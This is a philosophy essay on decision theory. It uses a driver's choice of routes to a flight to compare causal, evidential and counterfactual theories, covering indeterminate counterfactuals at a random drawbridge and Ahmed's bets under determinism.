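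A commenter on the same post changes the troll's rule so that it blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent, where X is whatever system the agent uses for counterfactual reasoning. If X can do what PA does, the original argument still works with X in place of PA. Demski answers that X can be too weak for this, since counterfactual reasoning may have to break the laws of logic anyway. But he accepts that an agent with the wrong starting beliefs could still fall for the argument. His proposal allows a rational agent to cross but doesn't show that refusing is irrational. It also leaves open what supports the expectation of 10 apart from the convenient result.

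The troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski dismisses this version because the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't reason as EDT does, while agents who follow EDT don't cross. Nobody could cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

Some would call the original troll unfair too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would want to leave its future decisions unmodified, and assumes that it is unfair to punish agents for the details of how they think. The troll seems to do this, because it reacts to why the agent crosses. Excluding such cases may be reasonable in a theorem about trust, but it doesn't explain why the agent was certain of an explosion. The paper still uses conditional expectation to value actions, and its formulas make sense only if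 the agent doesn't already know what it will do.

A more recent design called MUPI also relies on this kind of uncertainty. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* (2026), a MUPI agent is unsure which universe it is in and which policy it is running. When it considers an action, it updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it takes that action, so it doesn't need logical counterfactuals. But such an agent can still be misled about its rare choices. If it takes the highway mainly in universes where its steering has failed, updating on "I take the highway" will make the highway look like a bad option even when the road is clear.

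## What should an agent do when no fact settles what the other route would have brought?

In most versions of the case so far, the highway was clear or jammed regardless of which route the driver took. In this version, a drawbridge crosses the highway. When a car arrives, and only then, a truly random device fires and either lowers the bridge or leaves it up. It lowers the bridge with probability 0.7. If the driver gets through, she is early, which is worth 10, and if the bridge stops her, she misses the flight, which is worth 0. The local road is still worth 5.

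This is the random gate with better odds, and the obvious calculation gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she should take the highway. But suppose she takes the local road, so the device never fires. As at the gate, neither the wiring nor the laws of nature settle whether she would have got through. There are two possible answers:

- If she were to take the highway, she would get through.
- If she were to take the highway, the bridge would stop her.

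If one of these is true and she doesn't know which, the 0.7 can be her credence in the first. If neither is true, it is much harder to say what the 0.7 is a probability of, and the earliest version of causal decision theory goes badly wrong.

### A score of zero

That version comes from Robert Stalnaker and from Gibbard and Harper. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, writes its formula as

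U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

This is the usual expected-utility sum, with each outcome's value V(O) weighted by the agent's credence that O would come about if she did A. The formula assumes what Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy. For every available act A and every possible world, there must be an outcome O such that it is true in that world that O would come about if she did A.

Suppose the assumption fails at the drawbridge, so that neither counterfactual is true in any world, and the driver knows this. Her credence in each is then 0, so the highway scores 0 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 0 and ranks below the local road.

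The highway gets this 0 because the formula's weights add up to 0 instead of 1, so it doesn't produce the average it should. The 0 doesn't mean that the highway is bad. The fault becomes obvious if we subtract 20 from every payoff, which doesn't change what she prefers, just as switching from Celsius to kelvin doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

| | Highway, weighted by the chances | Highway, by the formula | Local road |
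|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Every payoff lowered by 20 | −13 | 0 | −15 |

The formula now favours the highway. That happens to be the right choice, but the highway would still score 0 if the chance of getting through were one in a thousand. The ranking depends on where we set the zero point on the scale, which we chose arbitrarily.

In Gallow's example, you are offered a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so you lose $99 on heads and $100 otherwise. If it is indeterminate which you would lose, your credence in each counterfactual is 0, and taking the bet scores 0. Refusing also scores 0, since you lose nothing, so the theory permits you to take the bet. A coarser list of outcomes would deal with this case, since "you would lose at least $99" is true however the coin would land. It wouldn't help the driver, because one of her two outcomes is better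 than the local road and the other is worse.

### Is one of the answers true anyway?

Stalnaker accepted conditional excluded middle, the principle that either A □→ C or A □→ not-C is true. David Lewis rejected it, and Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, lays out his argument using a patient who might take a treatment. For the driver, it goes like this:

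1. If she took the highway, there would be a 0.3 chance of the bridge stopping her.
2. So if she took the highway, the bridge could stop her.
3. Suppose that if she took the highway, she would get through.
4. Then if she took the highway, she would get through and the bridge could stop her, which is absurd.
5. So it isn't true that she would get through. By the same reasoning, it isn't true that the bridge would stop her.

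The fourth step is the doubtful one. If she takes the highway and gets through, we can say without absurdity that she got through although the bridge could have stopped her. A defender of the principle can treat the counterfactual in the same way. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, sides with Lewis. He finds it inconsistent to say that a match would light if struck but might not light if struck, though he accepts "it would very probably light, but it might not".

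If there is always an answer, the driver's problem disappears. She doesn't know which counterfactual is true, but her credence that she would get through is 0.7, so the formula gives 7. However, this view requires a very odd kind of fact about a device that never fired, one that could have been different even if everything else in the world were the same. The traffic made it true that she would be early, but nothing similar makes it true that she would get through, because the device's wiring determines only how probable that is.

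Stalnaker's position avoids such facts but gives the driver less help. On his account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the single nearest world where its antecedent holds. Dorothy Edgington (2008) points out in *Counterfactuals* that there is never just one nearest world when the antecedent is false. If you didn't strike a match, for example, you could have struck it with any number of slightly different hand movements. Stalnaker therefore considers every permissible choice of nearest world. A counterfactual is true if it comes out true on every choice, false if it comes out false on every choice, and otherwise indeterminate.

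The driver gets through on some permissible choices, and the bridge stops her on others. Each choice makes one of the two counterfactuals true, so "either she would get through or the bridge would stop her" is true on all of them. Neither counterfactual is true on every choice, so both are indeterminate. Conditional excluded middle therefore holds, but counterfactual determinacy, which Gallow notes the formula needs, fails. If the driver's credence in a counterfactual is her credence that it is true, the highway is back to 0.

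Edgington reports that several people, including her, have tried to give indeterminate counterfactuals some other kind of probability, and that all the attempts ran into difficulties. She suspects that someone would have found a promising approach by now if there were one.

Lin draws an unusual argument for conditional excluded middle from statistics. Researchers in medicine and economics often use the Rubin causal model, which Lin describes as a card game. Nature deals each patient two cards, face down. One shows whether the patient would recover with the treatment, and the other shows the same without it. At most one card is turned over, but both already have "cured" or "not cured" printed on them, so the game assumes conditional excluded middle. The driver would likewise have a highway card marked "through" or "stopped" before she reached the junction.

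Researchers rely on this assumption when they offer people a treatment and let them refuse. They sort people into those who would take it only if offered it, those who would take it only if not offered it, those who would take it either way, and those who never would. They find the size of the first group by subtracting the other three from the whole. This works only if the groups cover everyone, and they might leave out anyone for whom no fact settles what they would do. Applications of this method underpinned the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics. Scientists have kept the assumption even though the statistician Philip Dawid challenged it in 2000 on grounds much like Lewis's.

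The success of Rubin's model doesn't show that there is a fact about what the highway would have brought the driver. Lin makes the case that our best science needs such facts, then undermines it by constructing a theory that gets the same results without conditional excluded middle. The theory combines Rubin's model with causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams of causes with probabilities attached.

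Andrew Bacon argues that value determines which conditional we should use in deliberation. An expected value ought to be the expectation of something, and the natural candidate is the value the act would actually have. The right conditional is then the one that specifies this value. In the drawbridge case, the highway's value would be 10 or 0, and the driver's 7 would be her estimate of it. This is a good reason to want an answer about the device, though it doesn't show that there is one. Someone who denies that there is an answer can reply that the highway has an actual value only if she takes it, and that until then it has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10.

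### Averaging over chances

Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what would happen, but he accepted that there is a fact about what the chances would be, and his repair relies only on the chances. "If she were to take the highway, her chance of getting through would be 0.7" is true even if she never goes near the bridge.

He called a full account of how the things an agent cares about depend on her options a dependency hypothesis, K. For Lewis, each hypothesis is a list of counterfactuals, one for each option, stating the chances that the option would produce. The expected utility of an option is then

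U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

where V(A and K) is the value she expects from doing A if K is correct. The driver knows how the device works, so she has only one hypothesis to consider, and the highway is worth 7. If we subtract 20 from every payoff, it is worth −13 and the local road is worth −15. The weights add up to 1 again, so the choice of zero no longer matters.

The averaging matters if she is unsure which device is installed. Suppose the county has fitted either the usual one or a cheaper model that lets cars through with a chance of only 0.2, and she thinks the two equally likely. The highway is then worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, so she should take the local road. She could find out which device it is by calling the county office, but nobody there could tell her what it would have done this morning.

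Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid counterfactuals as far as possible because he found them ambiguous. His hypotheses describe the factors that affect the outcome but are outside the agent's influence when she chooses. For the driver, these include the wiring of the device and the height of the river. Together with her choice, these factors determine the chances of each outcome. Skyrms defines the probability of a counterfactual in terms of these chances. The probability that the driver would get through if she took the bridge is her expected chance of getting through that way, which is 0.7.

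Gallow shows that Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas give the same values even if one holds more facts fixed, provided that each set of fixed facts determines the chances and neither includes information about how a chancy process will turn out. Skyrms also recovers the formula of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper. That formula gives the highway a value of 7 once the driver enters 0.7 and 0.3 instead of two zeros.

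There may not always be a fact about the chances, either. James Joyce thinks there is no answer to how likely a child you never have would have been to grow up to be a dentist, because nothing about the actual world makes one number more reasonable than another. Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel therefore use a method called imaging. For each way the world might be, the agent asks how likely each outcome would be there if she did A, and she averages the answers, weighted by her credences in those worlds. Where the chances are determinate, Joyce has her use them. Where they aren't, her probability for an outcome C must be at least the chance she expects C would have, and at most 1 minus the chance she expects not-C would have.

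Suppose the driver thinks it equally likely that the bridge has the random device and that it has a human operator, and that there is no fact about the chance of the operator letting her through. The device contributes 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the lower limit for getting through and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the lower limit for being held up, so the upper limit for getting through is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The highway is therefore worth between 3.5 and 8.5. The local road's 5 lies inside that range, so Joyce's limits permit either choice.

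Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, makes the more surprising proposal that when it is indeterminate what an act leads to, a rational agent picks a way of resolving the indeterminacy at random, and her pick then constrains her later choices. That seems tolerable in the operator case, where she has nothing better to go on. But if she arbitrarily settled on "the bridge would stop her" in the original drawbridge case and took the local road, she would be ignoring the 0.7, which is the most useful thing she knows.

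### Is this still causal decision theory?

The theories of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce can all be stated in terms of what would happen, or what the chances would be, without mentioning causation. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Hedden argues for replacing causal decision theory with a theory on which an agent evaluates an act by the outcomes that would be likely if she performed it, whether or not the act would cause them. Hedden counts Joyce's version as an example of this theory but not Lewis's, because he takes Lewis to define dependency hypotheses in terms of causation.

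On Hedden's view, the two theories can disagree when an outcome has a backup cause. In a case of Hedden's that Gallow discusses, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the first rock aside and break the window instead, but throwing takes some effort. You should save yourself the effort, because the window would break anyway. But if acts get credit for their effects, the fact that your throw would cause the result you want seems to count in favour of throwing.

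Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw, but denies that causal decision theory ever recommended throwing. Causing something is different from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, and you would be to blame for it, but whether you throw makes no difference to whether it breaks. According to Gallow, the "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories in terms of counterfactuals, and Skyrms was willing to accept a counterfactual version of his. Some of them occasionally wrote loosely about an act's "results" or "consequences". Gallow thinks this is because philosophers hadn't yet carefully separated causation from influence.

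Gallow's evidence suggests that this dispute is mostly about a name. Hedden prefers the formula from Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, and he is attracted to the idea that there is always a fact about what would happen. His remaining disagreement with Lewis and Skyrms is about what to do if there isn't. He thinks Lewis's halfway position is hard to hold, because anyone who doubts such facts will also think that there are sometimes no precise facts about the chances. Joyce's dentist example supports this reasoning, but the drawbridge example doesn't, because the design of the device fixes the chance exactly and leaves only the result open.

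### Probabilities without truth

Edgington goes further than Lewis or Skyrms. She holds that conditionals are neither true nor false, and that we judge one by supposing its antecedent and asking how likely the consequent then is. The resulting probability is therefore not the probability that the conditional is true. Many philosophers take this view of indicatives seriously, and she extends it to counterfactuals. On her view, "She would have got through" has a probability of 0.7 but no truth value.

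Her best evidence comes from how we judge a conditional after its antecedent turns out false. A doctor thinks it 90 per cent likely that Fred will be cured if he has an operation. Fred declines. The doctor has learned nothing new about the operation, so she still thinks it 90 per cent likely that he would have been cured if he had had it. On Lewis's account, the counterfactual is true only if Fred is cured in all the nearest worlds where he has the operation. The doctor knows that in some of them he isn't, so she should be certain that the counterfactual is false. Her confidence would fall from 90 per cent to zero only because Fred declined. Likewise, the driver's confidence would fall from 70 per cent to zero as she turned onto the local road.

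A supporter of Lewis can put the number inside the conditional, as Lewis's repair does, and say that if Fred had had the operation, his chance of being cured would have been 90 per cent. Edgington replies that the doctor may think the operation could have gone in several ways, some with a very poor chance of success, so no single figure holds in all the nearest worlds. She adds that it sounds contradictory to call "Fred would have been cured if he had had the operation" certainly false and then say that if he had had it, it is 90 per cent likely that he would have been cured. This second reply applies equally to the drawbridge, but the first does not, because every arriving car there has the same chance.

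Another way to keep truth would be to lower the standard for it. Jonathan Bennett considered counting a counterfactual as true if the consequent holds in almost all of the relevant worlds, and Hannes Leitgeb has developed a theory on which a very high chance is enough. A chance of 0.7 wouldn't qualify, so suppose the device lets 99 cars in 100 through and the standard is 99 per cent. "She would get through" then counts as true. A driver who knows the chance can be certain that the conditional is true, so by the original formula the highway is worth 10 instead of 9.9. The error is small here, but ignoring the 1 per cent chance could be disastrous if the hundredth car went into the river.

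The lower standard also allows true counterfactuals to imply a false one when combined. Edgington imagines a bag of balls numbered 1 to 100 that nobody has drawn from. "If you had drawn a ball, it wouldn't have been number 1" is true by the 99 per cent standard, and so is the same statement about number 2. Together they imply that the ball would have been neither, which has only a 98 per cent chance and so is false.

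Hájek raises several objections to Edgington, first questioning whether her numbers are probabilities. If two statements are incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their separate probabilities. But we normally define "or" and "incompatible" in terms of truth, which counterfactuals lack on her view. The driver's two counterfactuals avoid this problem because they share an antecedent. On the supposition that the driver takes the highway, she either gets through or doesn't, so 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1. Hájek accepts this, but doesn't see how to extend it to counterfactuals with different antecedents.

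Hájek also asks what these probabilities are for. Someone's credence in a statement usually shows in how she would bet on it, but a bet on something that is neither true nor false can't be won. Edgington could instead use a conditional bet, which is called off if the antecedent is false. Hájek's example is a fair die that nobody tossed at noon. Edgington would give a probability of 5/6 to "if someone had tossed the die at noon, it would have landed above 1". But anyone who knows the die wasn't tossed also knows the conditional bet is off, and would pay nothing for it.

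For the same reason, nobody can punish you for having inconsistent probabilities of this kind. A bookmaker could exploit only an imaginary version of you who stands in front of the die before noon, when someone might still toss it. Hájek grants that endorsing what this imaginary person does may reflect badly on you, and he considers the question open.

These objections are more serious for the driver who looks back from the departure lounge than for the one at the junction. As long as she hasn't ruled the highway out, she can make a real bet that she will get through on it, with the bet called off if she takes the local road, and 70 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar. The number also affects what she does, since it is her reason for taking the highway. For purposes other than choosing, such as judging afterwards whether she chose well, she needs counterfactuals about options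 she has already given up.

### What she can regret

Suppose she takes the highway and the bridge stops her. She knows what she lost, because the local road would have got her to the airport. If she takes the local road instead, she can't regret losing an early arrival, because no fact settles whether the highway would have given her one. She can regret only that she turned down a 0.7 chance of arriving early, which was worth more than what she got.

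Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, uses cases in which no fact settles what the alternative would have brought to distinguish two possible meanings of what an agent objectively ought to do. It could mean what an omniscient and rational being with the right interests would want her to do, or what there is most reason for her to do. Hare argues that the two sometimes conflict.

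The drawbridge shows one way that could happen. On a morning when she will choose the highway and the bridge will stop her, a friend who knows everything, including how the morning ends, would want her to take the local road. But if reasons come from what the options had to offer when she chose, there was more reason to take the highway, since a 0.7 chance of 10 is better than a certain 5. On a morning when she will choose the local road, the friend again knows everything, but no fact settles what the device would have done, so the friend can compare the roads only by their chances. It would be strange if what she ought to do depended on which of these mornings it was, and that favours going by reasons.

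Hindsight does sometimes supply a missing fact. Edgington describes a woman whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. "If I had caught that plane I'd be half way to Paris by now", she tells the mechanic. He has been listening to the radio and replies that the plane has crashed and she would be dead. The crash was extremely unlikely beforehand and had nothing to do with whether she was on board. Edgington concludes that when we look back, we start from the earlier chances and then take into account later facts that affected the outcome and didn't depend on the choice. Hájek points out that this isn't quite right as it stands. If the plane crashed because it was overloaded, her weight would have added to the load, so the crash wasn't completely independent of whether she was on board, but she would surely still have died.

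A small change to the drawbridge would supply a fact that settles what the other route would have brought. Suppose the device fires at ten past eight every morning, whether or not a car is waiting. The driver takes the local road and later reads in the bridge's log that it came down at ten past eight, just when she would have arrived. She can then correctly say that she would have got through, and regret her choice. If the device fires only when a car arrives, the log has no result for her to find, and the probability stays at 0.7 forever. Her decision is the same in both cases, because at the junction she knows only the probability.

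### If most counterfactuals are false

According to Hájek, we meet the drawbridge difficulty everywhere. Schwarz's *Unspecific antecedents* discusses Hájek's "counterfactual skepticism", the claim that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. On the analysis Hájek favours, A □→ C is true only if the chance of C given A was 1 shortly before A would have come about. Even on a clear highway with no bridge, there is a tiny chance of a burst tyre, so "if she were to take the highway, she would be early" is false. "If she were to take the highway, she would miss the flight" is also false.

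Hájek's second argument doesn't rely on chance. Suppose Bob's medication is guaranteed to react badly with alcohol. It seems true that if Bob had wine, he would have a severe reaction. But Hájek holds that a counterfactual with an unspecific antecedent implies the more specific ones, so this one implies that Bob would have a severe reaction even to wine with the alcohol removed. That is false, so Hájek concludes that the original statement is false too. The same argument applies to taking the highway, since there are unusual ways to do that as well, such as driving along it in reverse.

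Schwarz doubts that this is a real implication. "If Spain had joined the war, Hitler would have been pleased" sounds acceptable. Replacing "joined the war" with "fought with the Allies or the Axis" makes it sound wrong, because it then suggests that Hitler wouldn't have minded which side Spain chose. Given what we know about the war, the two antecedents are equivalent, so the difference seems to come from the wording. Schwarz thinks such sentences suggest the specific counterfactuals without strictly implying them. If so, the harmless wine doesn't make the general statement about Bob false, and the driver needn't worry about people who reverse along highways. But the burst tyre is still a problem for her if truth requires a chance of 1.

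Hájek's scepticism about counterfactuals would be a large problem for the formula of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper. Tyres can burst on the local road too, so a driver who accepted the scepticism would have a credence of 0 in every relevant counterfactual about either road. Both roads would score 0, and the formula would permit her to take either.

Hájek raises the same difficulty for moral philosophy in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. Objective consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best consequences, perhaps until the end of history. He argues that on one understanding this makes no sense, because it assumes that actions nobody performs have consequences, and that on another it has "a startling metaphysical presupposition". Hájek considers three ways to rescue the view. The first is to count only short-term consequences and not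 describe them too specifically. This doesn't help at the drawbridge, because no fact settles even whether the car would get across the river in the next few minutes. The other two are to understand consequences in terms of objective probabilities or the agent's own. The driver knows the chance and sets her credence by it, so the highway is worth 7 on both.

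## Which facts can back a conditional if the choice was already determined?

On an ordinary morning with no random device involved, the highway is clear, the airport is a known distance away, and cars travel at a certain speed. These facts make "if she took the highway, she would arrive early" true, and they are the same whichever road she takes.

A causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how some determine others, makes this answer precise. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, uses such models to say when counterfactuals are true. For the driver, let R be her route (1 for the highway, 0 for the local road) and C the state of the highway (1 for clear, 0 for jammed). Let V be her arrival, scored as before: 10 for early, 5 for just in time and 0 for too late. Then

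V := 10 × R × C + 5 × (1 − R)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the other way round. The driver takes the local road while the highway is clear, so R is 0, C is 1 and V is 5. To find out what would have happened on the highway, we intervene on the model by setting R to 1, leaving C at 1 and recalculating V. V is now 10, so she would have arrived early.

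Interventions do more work when the route has causes of its own. Take the driver who uses the highway only when she has left early, on the day when roadworks would make a late starter miss her flight. Let E be 1 if she left early and 0 if she left late. Her habit adds an equation:

R := E

V := 10 × R × E + 5 × (1 − R)

Today E is 0, so R is 0. To put her on the highway, we delete the equation for her habit, set R to 1 and leave E at 0. V is then 0, and she misses the flight. Her neighbour kept the habit equation, inferred from R being 1 that E was 1, and so predicted that she would make it.

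Anyone can write down a model that makes a given conditional true. Gallow describes one on which a man's toenail-cutting decided the 2016 US presidential election. For a model to be correct, its equation must still hold when we vary the variables on its right-hand side in situations not too different from the actual one, and those variables must not influence each other. The driver's model meets both requirements, since one more car doesn't change whether a highway is jammed.

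### If the past and the laws settle her route

Lewis and Stalnaker's closest-world rule gives the same answer for the plain case. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, sets out the usual test of closeness. The closest world in which she takes the highway should match the actual world in every particular fact before the choice and obey the same laws of nature. The rule therefore needs a complete world, with its whole history and laws, while the causal model needs only three variables.

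Laws are deterministic if any two worlds that obey them and match at one moment match at every moment. Suppose our laws are deterministic and the driver takes the local road. She would also take the local road in any world that obeyed our laws and matched ours until the junction, so no world in which she takes the highway can pass both parts of the test. Had she taken the highway, either the past or the laws would have been different. As Schwarz puts it in *Decision-making under determinism*, the past and the laws are each outside her control, but together they logically settle what she does.

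On Lewis's account, the closest world matches ours until shortly before the choice, when a small "miracle", a local violation of our laws, puts her on the highway. Cian Dorr keeps our laws intact, so in his closest world the universe has always been slightly different at the microscopic level, though its large-scale history is the same.

The plain airport conditional still holds on both accounts, because a tiny miracle in the driver's brain wouldn't cause a traffic jam, and traffic is part of the large-scale history that the other account holds fixed. If she only wants to catch a flight, it doesn't matter which account is right.

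### Ahmed's bets

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets for which it does matter. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a simple version about someone deciding whether to raise an arm, and it works equally well with two roads. Suppose that both roads are equally good today, and that the driver cares only about a bet on this proposition:

P: the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws that actually hold, determines that she takes the local road.

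Her choice of road decides the terms of the bet:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highway | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Take the local road | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She is certain that determinism is true. So if she takes the local road, P is true and she wins $1, and if she takes the highway, P is false and she loses $1. She can rule out both $10 results in advance. The local road seems the obvious choice, and it also ranks higher under EDT, with a value of 1 against −1 for the highway.

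CDT favours the highway. On Lewis's account, P would have the same truth value whichever road she took, because the closest worlds share our past and P is about the laws of our world. If her credence in P is p, the Gibbard–Harper formula gives

Highway: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Local road: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

The highway comes out 9 ahead whatever p is.

This is awkward for the idea of a backed conditional. If she takes the local road, "if I were to take the highway, I would win $10" is true on Lewis's account, and it rests on a fact about yesterday that her route doesn't affect. Yet it looks like a terrible reason to take the highway. The trouble is that although her route doesn't cause P to be true or false, P can't stay the same if her route changes and the laws hold.

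Not everyone thinks CDT is wrong here. Schwarz reports the opposite intuition to Ahmed's in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. Elga points out in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) that the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem applies equally to a bet like this one. P is either true or false, the agent can't affect which, and the highway has the better outcome either way.

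Ahmed's other bet is harder to dismiss, and Schwarz considers it the real challenge. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) describes a scientist who must end a paper by either endorsing or denying L, a system of deterministic laws. She is almost certain L is true and cares only about being right, so she should obviously endorse it. But suppose L is true and she endorses it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied L, there would have been a small miracle, L would have been false, and she would still have been right. A similar argument covers the case where she denies L. Whenever endorsing L would make her right, so would denying it, so CDT never rates denying L as the worse option.

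Elga treats the two bets as a dilemma for causal decision theorists, who want to affirm the deterministic theories they believe and also take both boxes. Fusco replies in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* by treating laws as predictors, like Newcomb's demon, and using the fact that causal decision theory's ratings can depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Dorr's account handles both bets. With the laws fixed, if the driver took the highway, yesterday would have been different, so P would be false and she would lose $1. L would be true whatever the scientist wrote. But Kment restores the problem with a small change to P, which now says that the laws, whatever they are, together with the universe's actual state at noon yesterday, determine that she takes the local road. Only a change in the laws could alter the new proposition's truth value, and Dorr's account doesn't allow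 one. The payoffs are the same as before, so CDT again puts the highway 9 ahead.

### Keeping the past and the laws in separate models

Gallow wants to keep two natural claims. If you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. To show what goes wrong without the first claim, Gallow adapts Ahmed's bets for someone who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated. Bet *a* pays $10 if no law is violated and nothing if one is. Bet *b* pays $1 if no law is violated and $11 if one is. She should plainly take *a*.

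On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT recommends *b* because it looks better whichever option she is going to take. If she is going to take *a*, taking *b* instead would involve a miracle and pay $11. If she is going to take *b*, taking *a* instead would involve a miracle and pay nothing. A matching bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr's account.

Gallow solves this with a causal model that has variables for the bet, the miracle and the winnings. The bettor's choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so we change the bet to *b*, leave the miracle at "none", and find that she would win $1. A second model, with the initial conditions in place of the miracle, works the same way, so both natural claims come out true.

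It seems to follow that the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same if she had chosen differently, which is impossible. Gallow blocks this step by requiring that a correct model contain only variables whose values can occur in any combination. The values of the bet, the miracle and the initial conditions can't, because the actual initial conditions and unbroken laws leave her only one choice. No correct model contains all three, so Gallow's theory doesn't settle whether the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same.

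The restriction has independent support. Suppose a die lands on 5, which is both high and odd. If a model could treat "high" and "odd" as separate variables, we would have to accept either "if it hadn't landed high, it would still have been odd" or "if it hadn't landed odd, it would still have been high", and both seem false.

Gallow also uses an example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson to show that you can control a conjunction without controlling either conjunct. Suppose you could flip a coin but don't. Nothing you could have done would have made "the coin doesn't land heads" false, since if you had flipped it, it might have landed tails. The same goes for "the coin doesn't land tails". But you could have made their conjunction false by flipping the coin. So perhaps the driver controls neither the past nor the laws, but it remains open whether she controls their combination.

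In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz raises eleven objections. One is that it should be possible to combine two partial models of the world's causal structure if both are correct. Another is that Gallow says you should accept a favourable bet on the laws and a favourable bet on the initial conditions, but finds it unclear what you should do when a single bet depends on both. Schwarz asks how you could be required to take two bets separately but not together.

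A more technical objection looks more damaging because it uses only models that Gallow allows. Suppose the laws contain a number that could have been 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, if the number is 1, some past event happened and you don't bet against it. If the number is 0, the event never happened and you do bet against it. A model can include a variable for whether unbroken laws of this general form hold, but leave out the number. Every combination of values is then possible, so the model passes Gallow's test. But it implies that if you had bet that the event never happened, you would have won. The past then seems to depend on your bet merely because the model describes the laws less exactly.

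Schwarz also imagines that betting on a coin changes which hand flips it. The simple model still implies that you would have won, even though it would have been a different flip. Gallow answers this well in the comments by pointing out that the bet now influences the coin through the hand, so the simple model is incorrect. Similarly, a driver whose car would set off a jam couldn't hold the traffic fixed.

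Even if Gallow can answer the other objections, the driver's bet on P is still a problem. In Gallow's versions, the agent already knows what the past was like or that there is no miracle, but the driver doesn't know whether P is true. Any theory that keeps P fixed while she changes roads will put the highway 9 ahead.

### Impossible worlds and irrelevant outcomes

Williamson and Sandgren think the scientist should treat "L is true" and "L is false" as the two states of the world. What she writes doesn't affect whether L is true, and whether L is true determines whether she is right. If her credence in L is 0.99, endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01.

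They need L to stay true when she imagines writing something else if this is to fit with counterfactuals, and they offer two ways to keep it true. The first is to word the bet so that it is about the actual world's laws, which stay the same whatever happens in an imagined world. The second, following Daniel Nolan, uses impossible worlds. The closest world in which she denies L has our past and our laws, even though together they rule out her denying it. Apart from that impossibility, it is as much like a possible world as it can be. Otherwise anything might be true there, and no counterfactual would be informative. Functional decision theory also supposes something impossible, but about algorithms rather than laws.

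Holding both the past and the laws fixed helps with L but not with P, because holding the past fixed already fixes P. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) proposes a different repair for that kind of bet. In its example, Simone is certain of determinism and 99 per cent confident of a proposition H about the past. If she bets on H, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that H, together with the laws, determines that she won't bet. CDT values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, although she can't win without breaking a law of nature.

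Sandgren and Williamson accept that "if I were to bet, I would win a car" may be true, but deny that it is relevant. If Simone is certain that an option could lead to an outcome only by violating the actual laws, she should cross out that outcome and rescale her credences in the rest. Betting is then worth −10 and refusing 0. Applying the same rule to the driver's bet removes both $10 results, leaving −1 for the highway and 1 for the local road.

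This is a sensible way to treat a true conditional that gives no reason to act, but it works only when it removes a whole outcome. Kment adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 0.6 chance of tails. If she takes the highway, she now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she takes the local road, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She could win or lose on either road without any law of nature being broken, so the rule crosses out no outcomes. CDT values the highway at 0.6p + 0.4 and the local road at 0.6p. But P is false if she takes the highway, so she can win there only with heads, a chance of 0.4. P is true if she takes the local road, so she wins there with tails, a chance of 0.6. The rule therefore still recommends the highway, which is the wrong road.

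In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon worries instead that the proposal may not recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

### Letting the question decide

McNamara keeps the Gibbard–Harper approach but holds that the right standard of closeness varies with the conversation or decision. "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" sounds right in a discussion of modern weapons, as "he would have used catapults" does in a discussion of Roman ones. On McNamara's view, a salient question determines what stays fixed, and it must have the same answer in the closest world as in the actual world. The agent's choice must not affect the answer, and every possible answer must be compatible with every option.

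For the driver on an ordinary morning, the relevant fact is that the highway is clear, so it is also clear in the closest world in which she takes it. For the scientist, the relevant fact is whether L is true, so she should endorse L. In Newcomb's problem, it is how much money is in the closed box, so McNamara recommends taking both boxes.

"Is P true?" fails the test because, given the driver's certainty about determinism, "yes" is incompatible with taking the highway and "no" is incompatible with taking the local road. That leaves only a trivial question with a single answer, which holds nothing fixed among the possibilities she takes seriously. McNamara shows that the driver's credence in each counterfactual then equals the matching conditional credence, so this version of CDT agrees with EDT that the local road is worth 1 and the highway −1.

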